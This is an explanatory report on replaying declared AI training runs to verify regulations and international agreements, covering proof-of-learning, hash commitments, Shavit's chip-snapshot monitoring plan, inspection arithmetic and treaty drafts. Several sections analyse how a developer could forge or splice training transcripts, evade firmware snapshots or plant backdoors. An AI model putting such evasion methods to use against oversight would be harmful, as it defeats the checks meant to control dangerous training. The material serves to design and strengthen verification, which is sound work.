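# Replaying declared training runs to verify AI agreements and regulation

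## What does it mean to check a training run by replaying part of it?

Replay-based verification checks how a developer trained an AI model. The developer hands over a record of the training, and an inspector re-runs parts of the training on other computers to see whether they produce the recorded results. The method began in computer security research in 2021. Since 2023 it has appeared in several proposals for AI regulation and for agreements between states, because a rule about training, such as a limit on the size of a run, is hard to enforce when the only evidence is the developer's word.

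The Prover is the company or state whose training is being checked, and the Verifier is whoever checks it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early plan for policing large training runs, considers two settings. In domestic oversight, a government checks companies within its borders and can penalise those that break the rules. In international oversight, other states or an international body check both companies and governments, much as Russia let American inspectors randomly check its missiles under the START arms treaties.

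### Steps, checkpoints and transcripts

An AI model of the usual kind is a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training typically starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a small portion of the training data, a batch, and measures how badly the current model does on it. That measure is the loss. The computer then works out which way each weight would have to move to bring the loss down (the gradient) and moves every weight a little in that direction:

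Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(Wₜ₋₁)

Wₜ is the weights after step t, L is the average loss on that step's batch, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Most real runs use an optimiser, a more elaborate rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients.

A training run is this step repeated many thousands of times. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small run in unusual detail. Training its language model, which has 1.6 billion weights, took 80,957 steps, 400 billion tokens (fragments of words) and about 28 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Things go wrong in runs this long, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and of the optimiser's running averages. The Open-1B team published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Their run stopped several times for engineering reasons, and each time they restarted it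 from a saved checkpoint.

To replay part of a training run, a checker restarts it from a checkpoint. Anyone who has the checkpoint, the code and the next batches of data can continue training from that point and see what weights result. Everything needed for this makes up the training transcript, which Shavit divides into metadata, data and checkpoints. The metadata include the settings, the loss function and the random seed, which is the number used to start the run's random choices. The data must be in their original order, because the same documents in another order give different weights.

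### Proof-of-learning

Re-running an entire transcript would settle most doubts, but it takes as much computation as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking only parts of it. The method was meant to catch thieves who claim to have trained a stolen model and contractors who take money for training but skimp on the work, not to verify treaties. In both cases, the honest trainer has the sequence of intermediate weights that leads to the finished model, and the cheat does not.

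The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which batches came in between. The Verifier picks a pair of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, Wₜ, and runs the k recorded batches through it. This gives the Verifier's own version of the later checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a distance between two lists of numbers (the ordinary straight-line distance will do) and δ is a tolerance fixed beforehand. Each segment ends where the next one begins, so if all of them hold, the whole path holds.

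The initial weights also need checking, because a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. Jia and colleagues therefore test statistically whether the initial weights are random. In their experiments with two image classifiers, the test detected training after an average of seven steps for one model and a single step for the other. If a run starts from an existing model, the verifier also needs that model's transcript.

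In the original scheme, the Verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, which needs no retraining, and replays the segments with the largest changes in each pass through the data. Large changes are suspicious because honest steps tend to be small, while a forger who tries to save work tends to leave a large jump. Later researchers found forgeries that this rule misses, and two recent protocols, *SciCheck* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026), choose segments at random. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, still lists the basic scheme as a policy option.

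### Why the match is only approximate

It may seem odd that the test has a tolerance at all. Same code, same data, same seed: surely the same weights?

A replay usually doesn't match the original run exactly, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with three numbers: 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order and rounding to the 16-bit format common in AI gives 23.390625, but swapping the last two gives 23.375. AI chips split each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different chip models split it differently. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order.

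One such difference is trivial, but it can grow because training feeds every result into the next step. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Jia and colleagues measured the drift on an image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, comparing it with the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. When they replayed one step at a time, they missed the recorded weights by about 0.1% of that distance. When they replayed the whole run in one go, with the same starting weights and batches, they missed by about 96% of it, so an honest repetition ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model.

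Working in segments saves compute, and it also limits the noise, because each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint and the noise has only k steps in which to grow. The tolerance δ must then be larger than the largest error an honest Prover would produce and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues still found a comfortable gap between the two with a checkpoint only about once per pass through the data. *SciCheck* divides the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, which is sensible because the same error means more when the weights moved little.

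However, the tolerance also lets through any falsehood smaller than δ, and Srivastava and colleagues point to studies in which forgers exploited this. Developers can remove the noise by fixing the order of every addition. Donaghy and colleagues did so with roughly a fivefold loss of speed, though Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, describe the training software of the large Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end.

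### Fixing the record before the draw

Spot checks provide little assurance if the Prover can rewrite the transcript after learning which segments the Verifier will check. The Prover could then compute those segments honestly and invent the rest.

A commitment prevents the Prover from substituting a different file later. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The Prover hands over the hashes and keeps the files. When the Verifier later asks for checkpoint 412, the Prover has to produce a file that matches the hash already on record.

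The Prover can commit to a record of 1,000 checkpoints with a single hash. It hashes each checkpoint, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that a given checkpoint belongs to the record, the Prover supplies the checkpoint and about ten intermediate hashes.

The order of events matters as much as the cryptography. In *SciCheck*, the trainer publishes the commitment at the end of each pass through the data, before the draw takes place. The draw uses a random value that did not exist when the trainer committed, such as the next block on a public blockchain. The trainer may then delete the checkpoints that were not drawn, which saves a good deal of disk space. *OVIG* follows the same order. The training data need hashes too. Otherwise, as Jia and colleagues observe, a cheat could publish false checkpoints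 and then try to concoct data to fit them. Shavit suggests that the Prover also commit to the settings and the batches before training starts, when nobody can know what weights will result. This is harder for reinforcement learning, where the model may generate its own training data during the run.

A commitment keeps a Prover from changing the record later without detection, but the record may have been false from the start. Comparing hashes is enough only if the training is exactly reproducible. If the replayed weights differ from the recorded ones in even the last digit of one weight, the two hashes will be unrelated, so someone has to load the actual weights and measure the distance between them. Developers guard those weights closely, which is why Shavit wants the comparison to take place on isolated computers that both sides trust.

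### What twenty replays can catch

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments of equal length and the Verifier replays 20 of them, drawn at random after the commitment. The replay takes 2% of the computing used in the original run. For a run like Open-1B, that means about 13 hours on the same 48 chips. Replaying also requires stored checkpoints. At the precision Donaghy and colleagues used, each checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes, so the full set would take about 16 terabytes. Shavit estimates that a single checkpoint may need terabytes for the largest models.

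Now let m of the 1,000 segments be false, and assume that a false segment always fails when the Verifier replays it. The chance that at least one of n replays hits a false segment is roughly

1 − (1 − m/1000)ⁿ

The exact figures are slightly different, because the Verifier never draws the same segment twice:

| False segments | Chance of detection, 20 replays | Chance of detection, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|
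| 100 (10% of the run) | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 10 (1%) | 18% | 65% |
| 1 (0.1%) | 2% | 10% |

If a tenth of the record is false, replaying 20 segments will probably expose it, and replaying 43 would raise the chance to 99%. But if only one segment is false, the Verifier would have to replay 900 of the 1,000 to have a 90% chance of finding it, which is almost as much work as repeating the whole run.

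Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a Prover that will cheat only if it expects to go on looking compliant. An 88% risk of exposure ought to deter such a Prover, but a 2% risk would hardly do so. Random sampling therefore works well for rules that a Prover can break only by falsifying a large share of the record, and badly for rules it can break by falsifying a small part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a transcript spliced together from two different runs, in which only the segment at the join is false. It recommends supplementing the replays with tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights. Donaghy and colleagues worry about backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can plant with only a few data points. Their remedy is to make every step exactly reproducible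 and to divide the checking of all 80,957 steps among many volunteers.

### Declared and undeclared training

All of this concerns a run that the Prover has declared. Baker and colleagues separate the question of whether the declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from the question of whether there were also undeclared uses.

Replay helps answer only part of the first question. A successful check gives the Verifier reason to believe that the transcript describes how the model was produced. An honest transcript may still describe a forbidden run, so someone has to check it against the rule by adding up the computation, searching the data for prohibited material, and testing the finished model. The replay has to be sound because these tests are of little use if the transcript is invented.

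Replay cannot answer the second question. An auditor could reproduce every step of Open-1B bit for bit and still not know what the same 48 chips did the following month, or whether the developers had another 48 somewhere else. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden data centres and undeclared work in known data centres as separate problems. Detecting undeclared work requires an account of what the known chips were doing the whole time, while detecting hidden data centres requires some way of knowing where the chips are.

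## How did the first proposal make replay part of chip monitoring?

A Verifier who only replays declared runs learns nothing about undeclared ones. Shavit's 2023 plan addressed this by monitoring the chips. Every AI chip would occasionally save a trace of its computation, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the Prover would have to explain each trace with a training transcript. The Verifier would then use replay to check the explanation. The plan is a design on paper, and in 2023 nobody knew how to build some of its parts.

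### From the chip to the training run

The Verifier first needs a list of chips and their owners. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, which efficient training needs. Shavit therefore proposes watching the factories, for instance with continuous video of the key machines, and following each chip to its buyer. If unfinished chips went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible for them. An international directory would link each chip's unique number to an owner, and owners would have to report resales and losses.

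Concentrated ownership would make the directory easier to compile. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so a few large entries would cover most of it. The remaining chips would be harder to list. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite data in which researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and the underlying dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, excludes smuggled chips in China.

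The traces come from firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its weights into shards, one per chip. To take a weight snapshot, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip at a random moment, copy its shard to the Prover's own storage, and compute a hash of the copy. The hash would stay in a part of the chip's memory that only the firmware can write to, or go to a central server that the Verifier trusts. The Prover would keep the weights themselves but couldn't later substitute different ones, because their hash wouldn't match. The timing has to be random because a Prover who knew when the next snapshot was due could load fake weights just beforehand.

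Chips could report their hashes remotely, and Shavit thinks this might be enough to deter most Provers. But a state has unlimited time alone with its own chips, and an attacker with that much physical access can defeat their security features. So inspectors also physically examine a random sample of chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site where the Prover sends the servers. They check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner hasn't secretly resold it, read the stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice, but later writers question this.

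Now the Prover has to account for every snapshot. A shard is useless to the Verifier on its own, since the Verifier doesn't even know how many other shards the model has. But a shard contains millions or billions of numbers, which follow almost entirely from the run's settings, random seed and ordered data. A Prover who invents a training history will struggle to find one that ends in exactly those numbers. Shavit requires a hashed transcript for each snapshot found, even one from a small and legal run, because an unexplained shard could have come from a run of any size. Refusing to supply a transcript counts as a sign of guilt, much as it would in a financial audit.

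The replay takes place on the isolated computers mentioned earlier, which Shavit calls a trusted cluster. The Prover loads the real files there, and the cluster checks them against the hashes. It then re-runs the segments the Verifier picked and compares the matching slice of the result with the chip's snapshot. The Verifier receives only a pass or a fail.

After a pass, the Verifier can use the same cluster to test whether the training followed the rule. For instance, it might search a sample of the training data for code that exploits security holes. A rule can combine several such tests. In Shavit's example, a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on writing code must score below a set limit on certain tests.

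Both steps must succeed for the Verifier to catch the Prover, so their chances of success multiply. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of drawing a chip that took part in a forbidden run, and twenty replays have an 88% chance of exposing the false transcript, as in the earlier example where a tenth of the record was invented. The Verifier would then catch the Prover about 79% of the time.

### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

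Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to stop thieves, who want to save money. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024), a later work on proving who owns a model, explicitly relies on this motive. Its security analysis assumes that a forger who trains without using the stolen model cannot reproduce it with less effort than the honest owner spent, since a forger who could do so would have no reason to steal.

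A state hiding a forbidden run, by contrast, has done the training, so it has the true transcript, with every batch and checkpoint, and can doctor that instead of making one up. It may also be willing to pay double the cost of the original run to keep the forbidden model. Shavit therefore defined a harder problem, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, in which the Prover must show that the transcript it reports is the original one, or very close to it.

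A protocol consists of rules R for how the Prover trains and reports, and a checking procedure V for the Verifier. V must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. A transcript counts as spoofed if the Prover has added or removed at least δ₃ training examples, or if its settings are at least δ₄ away from the real ones. The protocol is "J-efficient" if V takes no more than J computing time. It is "F-hard" if no forger who spends less than F can turn the true transcript into a spoof that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂. A Verifier wants J to be as small as possible and F to be very large.

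Two of these constants can make the definition too weak. If 1 − δ₂ is 0.99, a forger who succeeds half the time does not count as having broken the protocol, so this threshold must be much lower to be useful. A Prover who hides fewer than δ₃ examples has not produced a spoof under this definition, even though a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Shavit acknowledges not having a protocol that meets the definition. The existing proof-of-learning schemes were heuristics without security proofs, researchers had already fooled the original one, and the new problem looked strictly harder. The paper instead offers several ways to make forgery more difficult.

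Shavit would require every run to draw its initial weights from a known random-number generator with a short seed. Otherwise, a Prover could pass off trained weights as a random start, like the thief in proof-of-learning. It could also report one long forbidden run as a series of short permitted ones, each starting where the last one stopped. With the seed, the Verifier can regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the reported ones, and no one could find a short seed that happens to produce a half-trained model.

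The chip's firmware logs the hash from the advance commitment to data and settings, described earlier, so the log is proof that the commitment came before the snapshot. The Prover also doesn't know when the firmware will record the weights, so it can't plan a forgery around a particular snapshot.

The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does with some of its methods. The Prover then has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face, so it might not risk submitting a false one.

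The chip recorded only a shard of the model, so a Prover might try to keep the real shard and invent the weights around it. Shavit gives a plausible intuition, though not a proof, for why this should be about as hard as any other forgery. The invented layers would need a believable training history of their own, and at each step they would have to pass exactly the right signals to the real shard.

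Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, later built a replay-based protocol with a soundness theorem, which puts an upper bound on the chance that a record with a given number of false steps passes. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays occasional steps chosen at random. The fingerprint is a random projection of the weights, chosen so that a false change either shows up in the fingerprint or must alter a great many weights, which makes the change easier for a replay to catch. They tested the software on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and at the top of that range it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19.

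However, the protocol needs a trustworthy witness on the trainer's own machine. For the theorem, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographically secure witness. For the fast version, they use a deliberately scrambled program and assume the trainer cannot imitate, copy or modify it. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, the use they built it for, but a national intelligence service would have much more time and money to unscramble the program. The theorem therefore lets a verifier trust the transcript only if the witness can be trusted, and Shavit's firmware has the same weakness.

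### How many chips must inspectors examine?

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. They need to draw at least one chip that took part in the forbidden run and happened to save a snapshot of it. Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips to examine:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | chips to examine in each monitoring period | to be found |
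| p | desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | size of run that the rule concerns, in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an Nvidia H100) |
| T | length of the run, in days | 30 |
| C | chips that the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |

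The example is a projected model with 280 billion weights, trained by the recipe of Chinchilla, the DeepMind language model in the paper's title.

It looks worse than it is. At full speed, 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes an H100 about 114,600 days, so a Prover who wants to finish in a month needs 3,819 chips. That is H/aT. It makes up 3.8% of the Prover's 100,000, which is the chance that a chip drawn at random took part. (Real runs never reach full speed and would need more chips, so the assumption errs on the safe side.)

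The chip must also have saved a snapshot. If it saves one every ten days on average, at random times, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Multiplying the two probabilities gives each draw about a 3.6% chance of success. The chance that s draws all fail is (1 − 0.036)ˢ, which drops to 10% when s reaches about 62. Inspectors would therefore examine about 62 chips a month, or 758 a year.

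The paper's table has 771 a year, which is exactly what the formula gives if the Prover spreads the run over a full year, using 314 chips instead of 3,819. The two answers are close because a smaller group of chips is less likely to be sampled in any one month but goes through twelve rounds of inspection instead of one. Shavit works out the general case and finds that stretching a run, even a hundredfold, lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

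How often the chips save snapshots matters more. If they saved one every hundred days instead of every ten, inspectors would have to examine about 231 chips a month. But frequent snapshots can slow the Prover's training, because the chips in a run work in step and the others may have to wait when one freezes to save. With 3,819 chips each saving 0.1 snapshots a day, one freezes about every four minutes. In a run on 100,000 chips, one would freeze about every nine seconds. Shavit suggests setting the rate as low as detection allows.

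A Prover may lawfully train up to the limit, H, so a snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, and the formula only covers runs that reach at least 2H operations. To catch runs at the limit itself, the Verifier has to put half the limit into the formula in place of H, which doubles the number of inspections.

Provers could also pool their chips. A government might order ten companies to contribute a few hundred each, so that an audit of any one company would probably miss the run. To catch such runs, Shavit proposes that an international Verifier treat all the world's chips as a single stock. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the Verifier would need about 232,000 samples a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Shavit guesses that one inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, so the Verifier would need 232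 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The estimate leaves out the people who would match snapshots to transcripts and run the replays. With about three snapshots per chip per month, there would be a lot of matching to do.

### The same calculation for today's chips

The following figures estimate current requirements by applying Shavit's formula to the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. They assume H100 speed and otherwise keep Shavit's settings. The calculation is original to this report.

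| Run size H (FLOP) | Chips to examine per year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,540,000 | 1,540 |
| 10²⁵ | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10²⁶ | 15,400 | 15 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 3,100 | 3 |

The 20.2 million figure is probably in "H100-equivalents", a unit in which a chip twice as fast counts double, rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The difference hardly affects the result. In the formula, a and C appear only as a product, so ten million chips of double speed need as many inspections as twenty million ordinary ones. A mix of fast and slow chips is slightly worse for inspectors, because the Prover could use fewer chips by doing the forbidden run on its fastest ones. Inspectors could respond by sampling fast chips more often.

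The number of inspections depends mostly on how much training compute the limit allows. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, and a handful of inspectors could monitor the whole world for runs of that size. But the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcing a limit that low would take an inspectorate more than five times the size of the IAEA's.

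The stock also tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected it to grow at a similar pace for the rest of the year. Another tripling would raise the figure for 10²⁵ FLOP to about 463,000 samples a year, twice what Shavit budgeted for. Inspectors can keep the number of samples steady only if the FLOP limit rises with the world's computing power. A rising limit is fine if the danger comes from the largest training runs of the time, but much less so if it comes from a fixed level of ability, which tends to take less computing power to reach as time passes.

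### What the plan takes for granted

Shavit acknowledges that researchers disagree intensely about his first assumption, that the most dangerous models will keep needing very large training runs. The plan ignores small runs and the fine-tuning of existing models. It also cannot do anything about a forbidden model once someone has trained it, because the weights are easy to copy and will run on ordinary hardware.

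The plan also depends on those large runs continuing to need specialised chips. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange data quickly, and data-centre chips do this far faster than consumer ones (900 gigabytes a second for an H100, against 64 for a high-end gaming card of the time). Researchers had already shown that training over slow connections might be possible, though considerably slower and more expensive. Curtis and Wyckoff, who wrote a sympathetic summary of the plan, add that chips sold for other purposes, such as medical technology, could become good enough to train harmful models.

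Many of the chips that people already own lack the necessary security features, and some governments may never find them. Shavit expects these chips to matter less as newer ones overtake them, and growth figures partly support this. If every chip sold from January 2025 had carried the firmware, it would have covered two thirds of the world's AI computing power by the end of that year. The remaining third would still have been over six million H100-equivalents. Even the roughly one million chips that nobody can account for could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under three hours if someone managed to connect them all and run them at full speed.

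The exemptions look like a bigger problem. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from training. Schools and small laboratories might also need relief from the paperwork. The plan's guarantee would then cover only the chips that the Prover agrees to have monitored. If the Prover with 100,000 H100s had 1% of them exempted, those 1,000 chips, at full speed, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 116 days without producing a snapshot. Shavit hopes that Verifiers would press Provers to enrol more chips over time, but enforcing a limit of that size would require enrolling very nearly all of them.

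Finally, chips would run only firmware that their manufacturer had signed, and manufacturers would sign only versions that save snapshots. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. The firmware must also find the weights, which different training programs keep in different parts of a chip's memory, and prevent a return to older versions that didn't save snapshots. The scheme assumes an honest manufacturer, but a Prover that is a state might have the manufacturer build in a secret way to switch the snapshots off. Shavit recommends that chip designers publish the design of their security components so that rival governments can examine them, but leaves the wider problem of supply-chain sabotage outside the paper's scope.

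## Which later proposals for agreements rely on replay?

Shavit used replay only to check a Prover's account of the weights found on its chips. Later proposals for international agreements use it for different purposes, and some leave it out. Whether and how a proposal uses replay depends mostly on the rule it is meant to enforce.

Some agreements would ban large training runs. No Prover will declare a forbidden run, so the Verifier can only replay the permitted work that the Prover says the chips were doing instead. Other agreements would allow large runs on conditions, such as keeping certain material out of the training data. The Prover then declares the large run, and the Verifier can't test the conditions until it knows that the declared code and data produced the model.

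### Showing that the chips did something else

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each check that the other is obeying a ban on training models above an agreed size. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

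Inspectors locate the chips and exclude those that couldn't support a large run. The operator of each remaining data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, including a transcript for every training run. The Verifier then re-runs parts of the declared work on a trusted cluster. If the confirmed work leaves too little chip time for a forbidden run, the Prover passes.

The obvious way for the Prover to lie is to invent a permitted run that fills the hours of the forbidden one. The invented run has to be as large as the run it hides, which should help a Verifier who samples at random, but how much depends on how many chips the Prover owns. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is 13% of what 10,000 H100s could do in 90 days at full speed. If the Prover declares work for all of that time, and a replay of a false segment always fails, 17 random replays have a 90% chance of exposing the lie. The same run is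 only 0.3% of what 100,000 H100s could do in a year, so the Verifier would need about 725 replays for the same chance.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that operators could start keeping registers within a year, but that replay needed one to five years of research. They also expected replay to keep working as training methods change, because it applies to any run that can be recorded and reproduced.

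### Checking the conditions on a permitted run

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American think tank RAND, consider a wider range of rules. In one example, developers must test powerful models for whether they make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing a model widely. Other examples would require states to share their best models or limit military ones. Most of the work of verifying these rules is the same. The Verifier has to find out which models, data and code the Prover used, and can then run whatever tests the rule calls for.

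The RAND report divides this work into four subgoals. Replay helps with three of them:

| What the Verifier must establish | What replay contributes |
|---|---|
| The declared models and their outputs came about as claimed | Tests the claim directly, for training |
| The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires | Gives reason to believe that the tests examine the real ones |
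| Known data centres did no undeclared work | Confirms the declared work, which the Verifier then adds up |
| Nobody has hidden data centres, or scattered chips, that could break the rule | Nothing |

A sensible Prover that wants to cheat will target the subgoal the Verifier guards least well. Suppose replay exposes false declarations 90% of the time, but the search for hidden data centres succeeds only 30% of the time. The Prover will build a hidden data centre, so the Verifier's chance of catching it is 30%, and better replay would not raise that chance.

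Baker and colleagues also don't want to rely on a single technique, so they propose six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four subgoals by itself. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

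Replay and power meters together form one of six layers of verification. The meters indicate how much computing a data centre did, and a trusted cluster re-runs portions of the declared work to check that it was genuine. If forgers learned to beat replay, this layer would fail, but the other five might still expose them. However, in 2025 much of the technology for the chip and network layers did not exist yet, and interviews miss accomplices who lie well.

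The report covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Within that scope, a Verifier could check a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but perhaps not a rule about all of it, because a Prover can break the stricter rule with very little computing. Random sampling has the same weakness, which matters more for such strict rules than for a ban on large runs.

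The report allows either a government body or a third party to run the replays as Verifier, and leaves the choice of organisation to others.

### A draft treaty that does both

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a complete treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagine a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate inspections. Article IV of the draft sets limits by the size of the run:

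| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report beforehand, with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; checkpoints on request |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

Post-training is further training of a finished model. The draft counts any training of a model older than the treaty as post-training, because developers have already released many large models and nobody can withdraw them. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Even so, the limits are strict enough that they would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

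The articles mention re-running only once. Article VII lists six methods that the technical body may, but need not, use to verify what chips are doing, and the last is "rerunning of declared workloads", to confirm that the declarations are accurate. The other five are inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms built into the chips, and the operators' own declarations. The draft lets the technical body decide how much to re-run, where, and how closely the results must match.

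Under the ban, most lawful work on large clusters would be inference, which means running existing models for users. Re-running would then mostly mean repeating a sample of the models' answers to show that the chips were serving users and not training something new. Baker and colleagues also discuss extending re-runs from training to inference.

Replay could be more useful for the permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before such a run starts, inspectors read the code to check that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The list also helps enforce the draft's ban on research into better training methods, since Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar technique as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. But reading the code doesn't show that the developer then ran the same code. A replay would test this, because a secret improvement to the method would normally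 produce different weights.

The technical body would already have most of what it needs for a replay, since it can see the code and data in advance and can ask for checkpoints. But Article IV does not require a commitment to all the checkpoints before the inspectors choose which ones to see. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex, which could add this requirement.

These runs are also small enough to repeat in full. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the reporting limit, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the most the draft allows. At the same rate, a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat the largest permitted run in under twelve days, so the Verifier could check every segment instead of a sample. For a run the size of Grok 4's, replaying even 2% would take ten times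 as much computing as the largest permitted run. The number of runs might be a bigger problem than their size, since anyone with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the reporting limit in about a week.

However, the treaty doesn't depend on replay working. If the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about some chips, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep verifying that they stay off. So if replay failed and the technical body recognised the failure, the Prover would lose the use of its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat complete shutdown as the last resort. They value re-running and similar checks because these let permitted work continue, which should make governments more willing to sign.

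Versions of the draft differ on who would do the checking. *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the job to an international agency called the ISIA. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, its silence counts as approval, though it can extend the deadline. It keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In the version with the Coalition Technical Body, American and Chinese inspectors must each approve the run in writing, and the body passes on everything it learns to both governments. Each government would thus receive information about training by the other country's developers, which makes it more important that a replay reveal only whether the declaration was true.

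### Eight proposals compared

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals. Besides the works by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and MIRI's treaty team, the comparison covered *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, and a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The remaining three, all from 2025, set limits on training: Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

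| Proposal | Bans training above | Re-running declared workloads | Cryptographic proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | No | No |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | No | Yes |
| Wasil and colleagues | No figure | No | No |
| Harack and colleagues | No figure | No | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | No figure | Yes | Yes |
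| Scher and Thiergart | No figure | Yes | Yes |

Three of the eight proposals include re-running training, and four include cryptographic proof of training. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which a Verifier can call at short notice.

Proposals other than the three marked for re-running may also use replay. Koopmanschap and Barten's discussion of proof-of-training protocols cites Shavit's, in which the Verifier re-runs segments of the transcript, so the two columns overlap. Harack and colleagues, for instance, have a mark for proof of training but not for re-running, though the former may well involve the latter. Five of the eight proposals have a mark in at least one of the two columns.

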